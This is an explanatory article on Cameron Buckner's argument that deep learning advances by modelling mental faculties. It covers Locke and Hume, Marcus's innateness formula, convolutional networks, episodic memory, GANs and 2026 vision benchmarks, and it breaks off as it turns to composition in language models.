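# Cameron Buckner on mental faculties in deep learning: perception, memory, imagination, attention and social cognition

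## Why Buckner thinks AI needs faculties

Cameron Buckner is a philosopher of mind and artificial intelligence who holds the Donald F. Cronin Chair in the Humanities at the University of Florida. Deep learning is the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), Buckner argues that it has advanced by giving these networks rough counterparts of perception, memory, imagination, attention and empathy. Older philosophers called these general capacities the faculties of the mind.

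The argument belongs to an old dispute about where knowledge comes from. Empiricists hold that the mind starts without ideas and gets them from experience. Nativists hold that it could never learn what it does without some innate (unlearned) concepts, or innate learning systems for particular subjects such as grammar or faces. Among the empiricists, Aristotle compared the mind to a wax tablet, and the English philosopher John Locke compared it to white paper. Plato and Descartes were nativists, as was the twentieth-century linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children hear too little speech to work out their language without an innate grammar.

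In AI, the dispute becomes the practical question of what programmers should build into a system before training. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that their Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength "starting *tabula rasa*", from a blank slate. Critics of deep learning objected, and both sides invoked the old philosophical debate. Buckner would like to hold a contest between agents built with innate knowledge and agents built without it, to see which perform better or behave more like people. He complains that the nativists have set unfair rules for the empiricist side.

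### Marcus's formula

The psychologist Gary Marcus stated those rules most sharply. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. On this account, in a true blank slate *r* and *k* are zero and *a* is minimal, such as a rule for adjusting a network's connections after a reward. The rest comes from experience. Marcus attributes essentially this view to Locke and a similar one to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In a public debate in October 2017, Marcus listed ten things that an AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, a grasp of causality and a capacity for cost-benefit analysis. LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate.

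Marcus went on to show that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. Its programmers had supplied the rules, the structure of the board, a procedure for exploiting the board's symmetries, and Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations of a game and keeps statistics on how they turn out. This is correct, but it settles less than it seems to. Marcus himself cites mathematical results that *a* and *r* can never be zero, because any learner has to generalize in some ways rather than others. If so, nobody can be an empiricist in the formula's sense. The nativist philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis have made the same complaint about debates framed this way. Even the behaviorists, who hoped to explain behavior through conditioning, took innate drives, reflexes and biases of attention for granted.

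The problem with the formula is that each of its three innate terms counts both general-purpose and special-purpose endowments. An innate memory that can store anything and an innate list of grammatical rules both raise the total above zero, though only the rules should trouble an empiricist.

### Innate faculties without innate ideas

Buckner answers with a different reading of Locke and of the Scottish philosopher David Hume. When Locke calls the mind blank, he means that it starts without "ideas", which are its contents. He assumes throughout that people are born able to remember, compare and combine ideas. Hume relies heavily on the imagination, which lets people think of a city with golden streets that they have never seen. The nativist philosopher Jerry Fodor and his colleague Zenon Pylyshyn called this "cheating", since they took Hume to have allowed himself only the association of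 ideas. Buckner replies that Hume never accepted that restriction. He calls Locke and Hume's position "origin empiricism", which restricts where ideas come from but not the mental machinery that works on them.

A faculty may be only a name for the thing that needs explaining. Buckner discusses this objection in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* (2022), where he compares the medieval use of faculties to the old joke that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Following the Hume scholar Tamás Demeter, he thinks Hume worked more like an anatomist. Hume grouped several things the mind evidently can do, supposed that one "mental organ" did them, and left its workings for later inquiry. Hume doubted that anyone would ever discover how the imagination works. In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, Buckner hopes to replace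 these "black box faculties with specific neural network architectures".

Buckner also revises the basic rule of empiricism. Hume's Copy Principle holds that "all our simple ideas in their first appearance are deriv'd from simple impressions", which Buckner takes to mean sensory impressions. Read literally, this makes a concept a duplicate of a sensation. Buckner replaces it with a Transformation Principle, which says that the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". A mind may therefore start with operations that restructure sensory input, provided that none is specialized in advance for a domain such as faces, tribes or kinds of animal, though learning can specialize them later.

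Much of the argument depends on what "domain-general" means. For Buckner, an innate prey detector that responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue is plainly domain-specific, and a memory store that accepts any experience is plainly domain-general. Convolution is a harder case. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a pattern learned in one corner is recognizable in any other. LeCun's early work described this as prior knowledge about the task, and Marcus quotes the description as an admission. Buckner thinks the assumption is harmless because it is far weaker than the Euclidean geometry that Descartes and Leibniz believed was innate, and because it helps with many kinds of data that have nothing to do with space.

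Buckner would accept tree search too, if it works equally well in a wide range of other domains, though he finds it "more suspect" that DeepMind fitted the convolutional layers to Go before training. By the same standard, the built-in rules and the symmetry procedure must count as domain-specific. Marcus also fairly points out that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games used no tree search, so the engineers were matching the machinery to the class of game. Generality comes in degrees, and Buckner accepts that the distinction between domain-general and domain-specific mechanisms depends on how one counts the inputs a mechanism applies to.

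### The DoGMA, between Sutton and Fodor

Buckner calls his proposal the DoGMA, for Domain General Modular Architecture. It rules out innate ideas and concepts. An agent must instead derive its knowledge of particular subjects from experience, through several active faculties that cooperate, and engineers should model those faculties with separate network modules. A module here is a semi-independent part of a network that has its own wiring pattern or learning rule and exchanges more information internally than with the rest of the network. Fodor popularized a stricter sense of the word, in which a module handles only one subject matter and has no access to what the rest of the mind knows. Buckner drops both conditions, and he does not expect each module to match a single brain region.

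Earlier modular designs for AI include ACT-R and Soar, two long-running attempts to program a complete cognitive architecture. Architectures of this kind usually mix networks with hand-written rules, whereas Buckner wants networks throughout. He grants that most of these older architectures have the large advantage of being complete programs that researchers can run. Only parts of the DoGMA exist so far.

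The nearest empiricist rival to Buckner's view is that structure hardly matters. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of the field and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He points to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, and simpler methods with more computation overtook them. He concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods" for discovering what the world contains.

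At one end of his spectrum, Buckner places a radical version of Sutton's view, on which more data and computation alone will produce general intelligence. He adds that Sutton probably didn't mean this. Buckner thinks a better reading is that good architectural changes are the ones that turn extra computation into extra performance. The essay supports this reading, since Sutton speaks well of convolution in it.

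Even so, the essay poses a problem for the DoGMA. Sutton warns against "building in how we think we think", and a list of faculties taken from Locke and Hume seems to do that. Buckner's defense is that computer scientists discovered by experiment that networks need features such as distinct memory systems and control of attention to make decisions efficiently in difficult environments. This claim is empirical, so a large undivided network that did equally well would count against it.

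At the other end of the spectrum, Fodor held that nearly every simple concept is innate, including CARBURETOR and QUARK. Buckner notes that this claim is milder than it sounds, because Fodor meant that the mind has innate placeholders, which experience triggers and then fills with information. Most living nativists think much less is innate. The developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey propose a "core knowledge" of a few broad concepts such as OBJECT, AGENT and NUMBER, a view fairly close to the DoGMA.

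The evidence from infants is therefore important. Marcus cites a 2017 experiment in which human fetuses late in pregnancy distinguished faces from inverted faces, with no experience of either, and work suggesting that newborn chicks can recognize faces. Buckner responds that developmental psychology has had serious trouble replicating its findings and that empiricists have rival explanations, but he mostly leaves that debate to others. He will be satisfied if readers conclude that the need for innate, domain-specific structure is an open question. Laurence and Margolis (2024) have since made the rationalist case at book length in *The Building Blocks of Thought*. If results like the one on fetuses hold up, they would damage the DoGMA as an account of human beings, but it could still be useful advice for engineers.

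### What a network can show about a mind

Buckner does not claim that current networks have minds. He describes them as "at best, slivers of rational agents" and remarks that AlphaGo did not care whether it won. Current networks also lack bodies, personal histories and social lives.

At a minimum, neural networks can prove that it is possible for a physical system to extract a certain kind of knowledge from a certain kind of data without innate concepts. Buckner also wants to use them to learn how people actually do it. Similar behavior is not enough for that, because two systems can arrive at the same answer by different routes. Here he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Stinson. In *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models* (2019), she treats the unrealistic neurons of artificial networks as idealizations and asks which similarities between a model and its target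 justify drawing conclusions about one from the other.

Her answer, in Buckner's account, is that the network and the brain must share a "generic mechanism". Both must be instances of one abstract kind of mechanism, which the theorist specifies by its types of parts and the types of connections among them. Conclusions about the network carry over to the brain if they depend only on this shared structure, but not if they depend on other details of the network. Buckner's best example is vision, where convolutional networks and the visual cortex both seem to stack layers of simple feature detectors and layers of units that pool the detectors' output.

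Buckner concedes that the theories connecting features of networks to features of minds remain largely unknown. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary from a panel discussion of his book, describes the book's targets as "midlevel" processes, which are flexible, resist explicit rules and often end in a hunch. It adds that the kind of explanation Buckner wants also depends on describing the mental capacity accurately. If a philosopher misdescribes what imagination does, a network that performs some loosely related task will not explain imagination.

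### The five pairings

Each of the later chapters examines one faculty mainly through one philosopher. Besides Locke and Hume, Buckner draws on the medieval Persian philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna), the American psychologist and philosopher William James, and Sophie de Grouchy, a French moral philosopher of the Enlightenment. The networks he discusses include episodic controllers, which choose actions by looking up what followed in similar remembered situations; generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes examples and a competing network judges whether they are real; and transformers, in which each element of a sequence draws on the others.

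| Faculty | Philosopher | Network | Gap in AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | John Locke | Convolutional network | Recognizing a category despite changes in pose, size or position |
| Memory | Ibn Sina | Episodic controller | Learning from few experiences and keeping old lessons |
| Imagination | David Hume | GAN and related generative networks | Producing examples and combinations never met before |
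| Attention | William James | Transformer | Selecting what matters in a long or crowded input |
| Social cognition | Sophie de Grouchy | Early attempts only | Learning from other people and responding to their feelings |

When Buckner wrote, no network-based system had all five faculties. He calls the challenge of coordinating them the Control Problem, and he expected it to become more pressing as engineers added more faculties.

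### Is the DoGMA precise enough to test?

Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their otherwise admiring *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, object that Buckner doesn't state the DoGMA formally. They point out that it is a substantive claim about how minds are built, so researchers have to derive predictions from it to evaluate it, which is hard to do rigorously without a formal statement. Buckner discusses Marcus's formula and finds it wanting, but offers no alternative. They argue that he should either have placed the DoGMA within an existing framework like Marcus's or, more plausibly, have devised a new one that suits it better.

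Buckner calls the DoGMA an "empirical hypothesis" that empiricists should keep only while it fits the balance of evidence and supports fruitful research. He chose the name partly to warn himself and his allies against hubris. The negative half of the hypothesis seems testable roughly as it stands. Researchers can train a network without built-in concepts and see what it learns, but they can draw conclusions about people only if the training data resemble what people actually experience.

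The positive half is harder to define. Buckner allows that memory and imagination may be one faculty, that attention may be only a mode of the others, and that the modules may share many of their parts in the brain. He rejects eliminating the traditional faculties completely, but in his opening chapter he sets no limit on how many of them could merge before the DoGMA became a version of the single general learner at Sutton's end of the spectrum. The chapter also provides no measure of generality, so Marcus can count tree search as support for nativism while Buckner considers it compatible with empiricism.

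## Perception and memory: learning categories and keeping what was learned

Buckner has more evidence to draw on for perception than for the other faculties. An empiricist has to explain how a mind that encounters only particular things acquires general categories, and Locke's attempt to do so became notorious.

### Locke's triangle

Every triangle we see has sides and angles of definite sizes, but the general idea of a triangle has to cover all triangles. Locke concluded in 1690 that this idea must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". The Irish philosopher George Berkeley thought this was absurd, because any image of a triangle is an image of one definite triangle. He asked whether children must combine "numberless inconsistencies" before they can talk about sweets.

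Berkeley and Hume proposed that people reason with particular examples instead. Someone proving a theorem about triangles thinks of one triangle and lets it stand for the rest, ignoring its size and exact angles. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner objects that this leaves the puzzle unsolved. To ignore the right features, the thinker must already know which ones make something a triangle, and also that the examples are varied enough to represent the whole class.

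Buckner's own answer is "transformational abstraction", an instance of the Transformation Principle. A chair seen from the front looks little like the same chair seen from above. Computer vision researchers call such differences in position, size and angle "nuisance variation" because they make almost everything harder to recognize. Suppose each view of an object is a point in a space where similar-looking views lie close together. At first, a cat seen from the front may lie closer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues compare the categories at this stage to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball.

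Perception has to unfold the sheets enough to bring triangles closer to one another than to squares, but it doesn't need to make all triangles look identical. Buckner suggests that Locke's general idea is a region of this unfolded space. A region can contain triangles of every shape without being a picture of any of them, so Berkeley's point about images no longer applies.

### Filter, threshold and pool

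A convolutional network does the unfolding in small steps. The table shows a single row of pixels going through one round of processing, with higher numbers for brighter pixels. In the right-hand column, the edge between dark and light has moved by one pixel.

| Step | Edge in its first position | Edge one pixel to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 1 9 9 8 9 9 | 1 1 1 9 9 8 9 |
| Filter | 0 8 0 −1 1 0 | 0 0 8 0 −1 1 |
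| Threshold | 0 8 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 8 0 0 0 |
| Pool | 8 0 | 8 0 |

The filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor, so it responds where dark changes to light. The threshold discards any response below 2, which removes responses to the slight unevenness in the bright area. Pooling then keeps the largest response in each group of three. The output still shows that there is an edge somewhere in the first group, but no longer exactly where.

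If the edge moves one pixel further, it crosses into the second group and the output becomes 0 8. One round gives only a little tolerance, but a second round that pools these two numbers gives 8 in all three cases. Real networks repeat the cycle many times, with later filters combining edges into angles and angles into shapes. Units that pool over filters for different orientations also give some tolerance for pose. Programmers choose the layout, and training on examples sets the numbers in the filters.

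Buckner therefore defines abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given range of tasks, one format is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that a system must overcome in those tasks. His test case is the chair, because the roboticist Rodney Brooks once complained that no AI program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. By 2018, convolutional networks were labeling chairs in a standard set of cluttered photographs with 50 to 70 percent accuracy.

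Older, three-layer networks can in principle approximate any continuous function, so the advantage of convolutional networks is practical. Buckner cites a textbook calculation that a convolutional network can detect edges roughly 60,000 times more efficiently than a three-layer network, because it reuses the same small filters across an image.

An old objection to empiricist theories of abstraction is that things resemble one another in countless ways, so a learner must already have the category to know which resemblances matter. The networks Buckner discusses don't fully escape this objection, because they trained on photographs that people had labeled "chair" and learned from the labels which differences to ignore. Buckner leaves open whether such networks could learn the most abstract properties, such as number or logical validity, without extra components.

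The comparison with the brain has needed revision too. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple" cells in the cat's visual cortex, which respond to an edge in one place, and "complex" cells, which respond to it across a wider area. They inferred two patterns of wiring, which filters and pooling units imitate. Later work confirmed the two kinds of response but not the difference in wiring. Buckner therefore claims only that networks and cortex share a generic mechanism in Stinson's sense.

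### Adversarial examples and texture

Adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, cast doubt on even this claim. In the best-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Such images often fool other networks into the same wrong answer, even networks with a different design and different training data.

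Buckner first responded, in 2018, by narrowing the claim. He argued that a model of perception need not match people on unnatural images, just as a theory of grammar need not predict the mistakes people make when short of oxygen. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) gives a different reply, drawing on a 2019 finding by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that networks trained only on adversarial images could still classify new, natural ones. When the researchers removed the fragile features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate. The features that make networks vulnerable therefore also help them predict the right label.

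Buckner argues that these features may be artifacts, by-products of the way a system processes its input, rather than real properties of pandas. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a useful clue to where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. To tell artifacts from real features that people cannot perceive, he proposes that researchers work out which design choices produce which features, check whether very different methods find the same ones, and test whether intervening on a feature changes anything else.

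This is a good defense of networks as scientific instruments, which may detect patterns that people miss. It is a weaker defense of them as models of human perception, because a network that identifies pandas by features invisible to people has not formed its category as people do. But Buckner cites a study by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone that suggests people and networks see more alike than this implies. When shown nonsense images that had fooled networks, people could guess the networks' labels well above chance. Zhou and Firestone explained this by saying that networks capture what things look like but cannot distinguish this from what things are.

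The evidence on texture is harder to set aside because it concerns ordinary recognition. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The figure was 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and below 50 percent for each of the other three networks in the main comparison. Buckner had credited networks with seeming to share children's preference for shape over color, but the networks in this comparison did not prefer shape over texture.

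The researchers then gave the training photographs the textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the correct label. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on these pictures, classified by shape 81 percent of the time. Texture had evidently been a shortcut in the original photographs, because a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still got the right label into its top five guesses for 70 percent of them, compared with 10 percent of the repainted versions.

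An empiricist can welcome part of this result, since nobody had to build in a concept of shape. But the result also means that filtering and pooling alone do not yield human categories, because the same layers learned to rely on texture from one set of pictures and on shape from another. Children come to rely on shape without seeing pictures repainted in random styles, and the network's training doesn't explain how they do it.

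### Machine vision in late 2026

Leading models now answer most simple questions about images correctly, but not dependably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer all four variants correctly on all four tries.

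Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in general. But other tests also point to perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 percent of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added to *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models tested failed the same 16 percent of items in every run.

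Many of these errors differ from the kind that worried Locke. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Misjudged depth was the leading cause of failure for every model. The models often identified the objects correctly but misjudged how they were arranged. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, however, misidentified objects, people or roles still caused 20 percent of the failures.

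People make spatial mistakes too. On *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 percent of questions about whether objects lay within a certain distance, while people correctly answered 71.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the model and the people answered different subsets of questions. It is still relevant to the dispute with nativists, because the model had no built-in module for geometry.

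Convolutional networks are no longer the only leading models for image recognition. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses self-attention to let each patch draw on all the others. It has no pooling hierarchy. When trained on very large collections of images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks, but it did worse with less data.

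So convolution gives a network a useful head start in learning to see, but it isn't required. Buckner's definition of abstraction still holds, because it concerns which variations a network tolerates and not how it comes to tolerate them. He had already allowed in 2018 that other operations might serve the same function as pooling. The result doesn't help nativists, since a vision transformer starts with fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network does. It mostly supports Sutton's prediction that data and computation would overtake built-in structure.

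### Forgetting and replay

A network that has learned to recognize chairs may lose the ability when someone trains it on something else. This is called catastrophic interference, and it can happen in a network with only two connection weights. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With both weights at 0.5, it correctly answers 1 to the input (1, 1). An engineer then trains it only to answer 0 to the input (1, 0). Training reduces the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the network gets the new input right but answers 0.5 to the old one. If the engineer had kept mixing the old example into the training, the weights would have settled at 0 and 1, which give both answers correctly.

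Brains face the same difficulty. In 1995, the psychologist James McClelland and his colleagues proposed that mammals solve it with complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual episodes and keeps them separate. The neocortex changes slowly and extracts what many episodes have in common. The hippocampus replays old episodes, so the neocortex learns from a mixture of old and new.

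DeepMind used a form of replay in DQN, a program that plays Atari games, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015. A convolutional network received the screen pixels and estimated the future score each joystick action would bring. The program stored its recent experiences and trained the network on random samples from them, rather than only on what had just happened. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that turning replay off caused "a severe deterioration in performance".

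DeepMind scored each game on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional games tester:

score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached at least 75% of the human score on 29 of them. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Replay protected what DQN learned within a game, but these results don't show that it could keep old skills while learning new ones, because DeepMind trained a fresh network for each game.

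### Episodic control

Replay also left learning slow. Programs like DQN needed tens of millions of interactions with a game, or hundreds of hours of play, to reach human level. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, tried to speed this up by letting a program act directly on its memories. Their controller keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each situation *s* and action *a*. At the end of a game, it works back through its moves and updates each entry with the return *R*, which is the total reward that followed the move:

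*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *R*, if the table has no entry yet

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← the larger of *Q*(*s*, *a*) and *R*, otherwise

If going left at a certain junction once led to 40 points and now leads to 25, the entry stays at 40, but it rises to 60 if going left later leads to 60. At a junction the controller has never seen, it averages the entries for the *k* most similar situations. With *k* = 3 and neighboring values of 60, 30 and 30, the estimate for going left is 40. Apart from an occasional random move, the controller chooses the action with the highest estimate.

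Blundell and colleagues tested the controller on five Atari games and three levels of a 3D environment called Labyrinth. On all five games, it learned faster at first than DQN and A3C, another leading method. Atari suits a lookup table, since between 10 and 60 percent of the situations, depending on the game, exactly matched one in memory. In Labyrinth, fewer than 0.1 percent did. Even so, on a level where the agent had to collect apples and avoid lemons, the controller needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that took A3C more than 40 million. In a maze with rare rewards, it learned to score above zero within 20 to 30 million frames, which A3C never did.

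Slower methods eventually overtook the controller on two of the Atari games and on the simplest Labyrinth level. Its update rule is also flawed because it never lowers an entry. Suppose one action yields 10 points once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise, while another always yields 5. Once the first action has yielded 10, the controller will prefer it indefinitely. The researchers acknowledge that the rule doesn't suit environments with much randomness.

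Episodic control depends on perception too, because the memory of one situation can help in a new one only if the system recognizes the two as similar. The researchers compared situations using either a random compression of the pixels or features a network had learned. On Atari the choice usually made little difference, but in Labyrinth the learned features worked better. This fits Buckner's view that separate faculties cooperate.

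The episodic controller is only half of a complementary learning system. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) points out that episodic control and its variants do not evaluate actions with a fast and a slow system running in parallel. DQN had a slow learner that trained on replayed experiences, while the episodic controller had a fast memory that was not used to train a slower one.

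### Ibn Sina's sheep

Buckner pairs these systems with Ibn Sina, who divided the mind's inner senses into several faculties. One retains the appearance of things. Another, usually translated as "estimation", grasps what a thing means for the animal, and memory stores what estimation has grasped. In Ibn Sina's example, a sheep senses a wolf's hostility, although hostility has no color or shape.

The episodic controller does something roughly like this, since it stores each situation along with how well things turned out. But its entries record points in a game, and nothing in it corresponds to fear. The sheep is also an awkward example for an empiricist, because Ibn Sina thought its fear was innate. His example of a dog that fears sticks after a beating is closer to what the controller does.

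Rushing and Herrmann doubt that engineers can learn much from Buckner's use of Ibn Sina. Buckner sets aside Ibn Sina's mistakes about the brain and keeps the broad idea of a hierarchy that turns sensory information into increasingly abstract formats. They reply that this idea would already be familiar to machine learning researchers, who have taken more detailed and plausible versions of it from cognitive science. The history of episodic control supports them, since Blundell and colleagues credit that method to a 2007 paper on the hippocampus by Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan. The more specific suggestion, that memory should record what a situation means for the agent, was also familiar, because reinforcement learning already assigns values to situations.

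Most of today's language models avoid catastrophic interference because their weights stay fixed after release and agents built on them keep new information in separate memory stores. The stores serve as an agent's fast memory and the weights as its slow memory, but the agent's experiences change the weights only if the developer uses them to train the model again.

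## Imagination and attention: making new ideas and selecting what matters

Memory is of limited help in a situation unlike any the agent has met before. In his interview with Brain Inspired, Buckner presents imagination as a solution. A system that can recombine its experiences can predict what a new mixture of features would look like, or what would happen if it did something it has never done. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, Buckner noted that imagination had been explored in few network-based systems, although most had some form of memory.

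### Fodor's two problems for Hume

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Hume used the imagination to explain how people form general ideas and reason from causes to effects. Fodor, who had called such appeals to the imagination cheating, listed several operations of thought that he believed empiricists couldn't explain.

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf describes two of Fodor's problems in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*. The Instantiation Problem is about how one idea brings up the right next one. If someone has often heard a bell before eating, the idea of a bell brings up the idea of food, and something in the mind has to produce that second idea. The Compositionality Problem is about how known ideas combine into new ones. Hume's example was the New Jerusalem, a city with golden streets.

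Buckner instead describes the first problem as "synthesizing exemplars of abstract categories for use in reasoning", such as coming up with one particular triangle when a proof calls for a triangle. The networks he has in mind are much better suited to this version of the problem.

### How networks produce new examples

The compressed codes that a convolutional network makes from pictures form what researchers call a latent space. A generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced in 2014, works in the opposite direction. Its generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). A second network, the discriminator *D*, receives either a generated image or a real photograph *x* and outputs the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the two networks in turn, using one objective:

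min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

E stands for an average over many images. The total is high when the discriminator gives photographs high probabilities and generated images low ones, so training changes *D* to raise it and *G* to lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives a photograph 0.9 and a generated image 0.2. With natural logarithms, the total is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its image gets 0.6, the total falls to about −1.02. The discriminator then trains on the improved images, and the two networks keep alternating in this way. If the generated images matched the photographs perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than give every image 0.5, for a total of −1.39.

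The generator improves only through the discriminator's scores. It never receives a photograph or a concept of a face or a cat. Buckner concludes that a physical system can produce examples of a category without innate knowledge of that category. He calls such networks a "partial model" of the imagination.

Variational autoencoders are better suited to explaining how features blend. An encoder maps each picture to a small cloud of points in latent space, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from a point in the cloud. Training penalizes both poor reconstructions and clouds that differ too much from a common distribution. The second penalty makes the clouds overlap, so a point between two familiar pictures usually decodes into a sensible picture. If pictures of horses lie near (4, 0) and adding wings shifts a point by (0, 3), a winged horse should lie near (4, 3).

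Buckner reports that some directions in latent space correspond to single features. A GAN can show an object in poses absent from its training pictures by moving along the direction for rotation. He also gave a GAN-based program Hume's examples, including the New Jerusalem, and got dreamlike images with recognizable features of what he had asked for. He also describes Creative Adversarial Networks, which reward a generator for pictures that pass as art but fit no established style.

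Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for making images. Engineers add noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise, so that it can later start from pure noise and remove it step by step, without a discriminator. The change suggests that the contest between two networks was an engineering convenience rather than a discovery about the imagination. But it does little to weaken Buckner's argument, because he wrote that the details of training don't matter to an empiricist as long as the network learns from experience.

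### Trying out actions in advance

People also use imagination to choose between actions. In 2017, DeepMind built a version of this into its Imagination-Augmented Agents. The researchers trained one network to predict the next screen of a game, and any reward, from the current screen and a possible action. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate several steps ahead for each available action. Another network summarizes each simulation, and the agent chooses its move using these summaries and its ordinary analysis of the screen.

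The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The agent solved 85 percent of levels, compared with less than 60 percent for a standard agent without simulations. It still performed well with a poor prediction network because it had learned how much to rely on the simulations.

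This is the clearest case in which adding something like imagination made an agent choose better. However, simulation doesn't have to come from deep learning. *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Gan, 2025) describes systems that use internal simulation to find out which actions an object allows. They perform about as well as deep-learning models and need less data, though researchers still have to show that the approach works widely. Such systems support Buckner's view that imagination is useful, but not his preference for building every module from neural networks.

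### Bells, food and cubes behind cylinders

Weiskopf objects that GANs don't address the Instantiation Problem at all. A GAN can go from a general representation of bells to an image of one bell, as people do when asked to picture one, but Fodor wanted to know why the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food. The idea of a bell contains no record of the meals that followed earlier bells, so using imagination only to inspect that idea will not reveal the connection.

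Weiskopf is right about GANs, but neural networks in general can solve the problem. Training a network on bells followed by food changes its connection weights so that it produces "food" when it receives "bell". The weights therefore store the history that the idea itself lacks. Weiskopf mentions that Fodor himself described a solution based on neural networks. But this solution doesn't help Buckner's pairing, because it comes from ordinary network learning and would work without a separate faculty of imagination.

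Weiskopf's other objection is that image models combine ideas badly. Buckner's book had praised DALL-E and its successors because their pictures depend on the grammatical relations in the prompt. DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Weiskopf cites tests by Martha Lewis and colleagues in which CLIP was correct more than 92 percent of the time on single objects, such as "red cube". With two objects, as in "red cube and blue sphere", it was correct on 31.4 percent of the cases reserved for testing generalization. On relations such as "cube behind cylinder", its accuracy was 0 percent.

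In another study Weiskopf cites, researchers gave CLIP 10,000 captioned images of a simple world that contained only a sphere, a cylinder and a cube. Further training raised its scores on the training examples, but it still failed on new ones. Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman asked people whether 1,350 images made by DALL-E 2 matched the relations described in the prompts, and on average people said yes only 22.2 percent of the time. DALL-E 2 did well with a child touching a bowl but poorly with a monkey touching an iguana, so it may have succeeded in some cases because the scenes were familiar.

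Amita Kamath and her colleagues ran a test on CLIP that bears on the idea that networks compose by moving around in latent space. Subtracting CLIP's code for a mug under a table from its code for a mug on a table, then adding the code for a bowl under a table, should give a result closest to the code for a bowl on a table. It rarely did. In CLIP, moving along a direction did not reliably capture which object was on top, though such a move may add a feature like wings to a horse.

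Image models have improved greatly since these tests. On GenEval, an automated test of whether pictures match their prompts, DALL-E 2 placed two objects as requested about 10 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, released in 2025, did so about 75 percent of the time, though it gave two objects the right colors only about 61 percent of the time. In the 2026 perception tests described earlier, leading models also made mistakes about spatial arrangement, but they were far from failing completely.

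Weiskopf's figures therefore no longer describe the best systems. His conclusion about human imagination is harder to overturn, because the systems' training doesn't resemble human experience. A model that learned the relation "behind" from an enormous collection of captioned pictures shows that a network can learn it, but not that children learn it the same way.

### Composition in language

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, take up the same problem for language. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a dilemma in 1988 by arguing that neural networks either can't account for such abilities or can do so only by implementing a classical system of symbols and rules.

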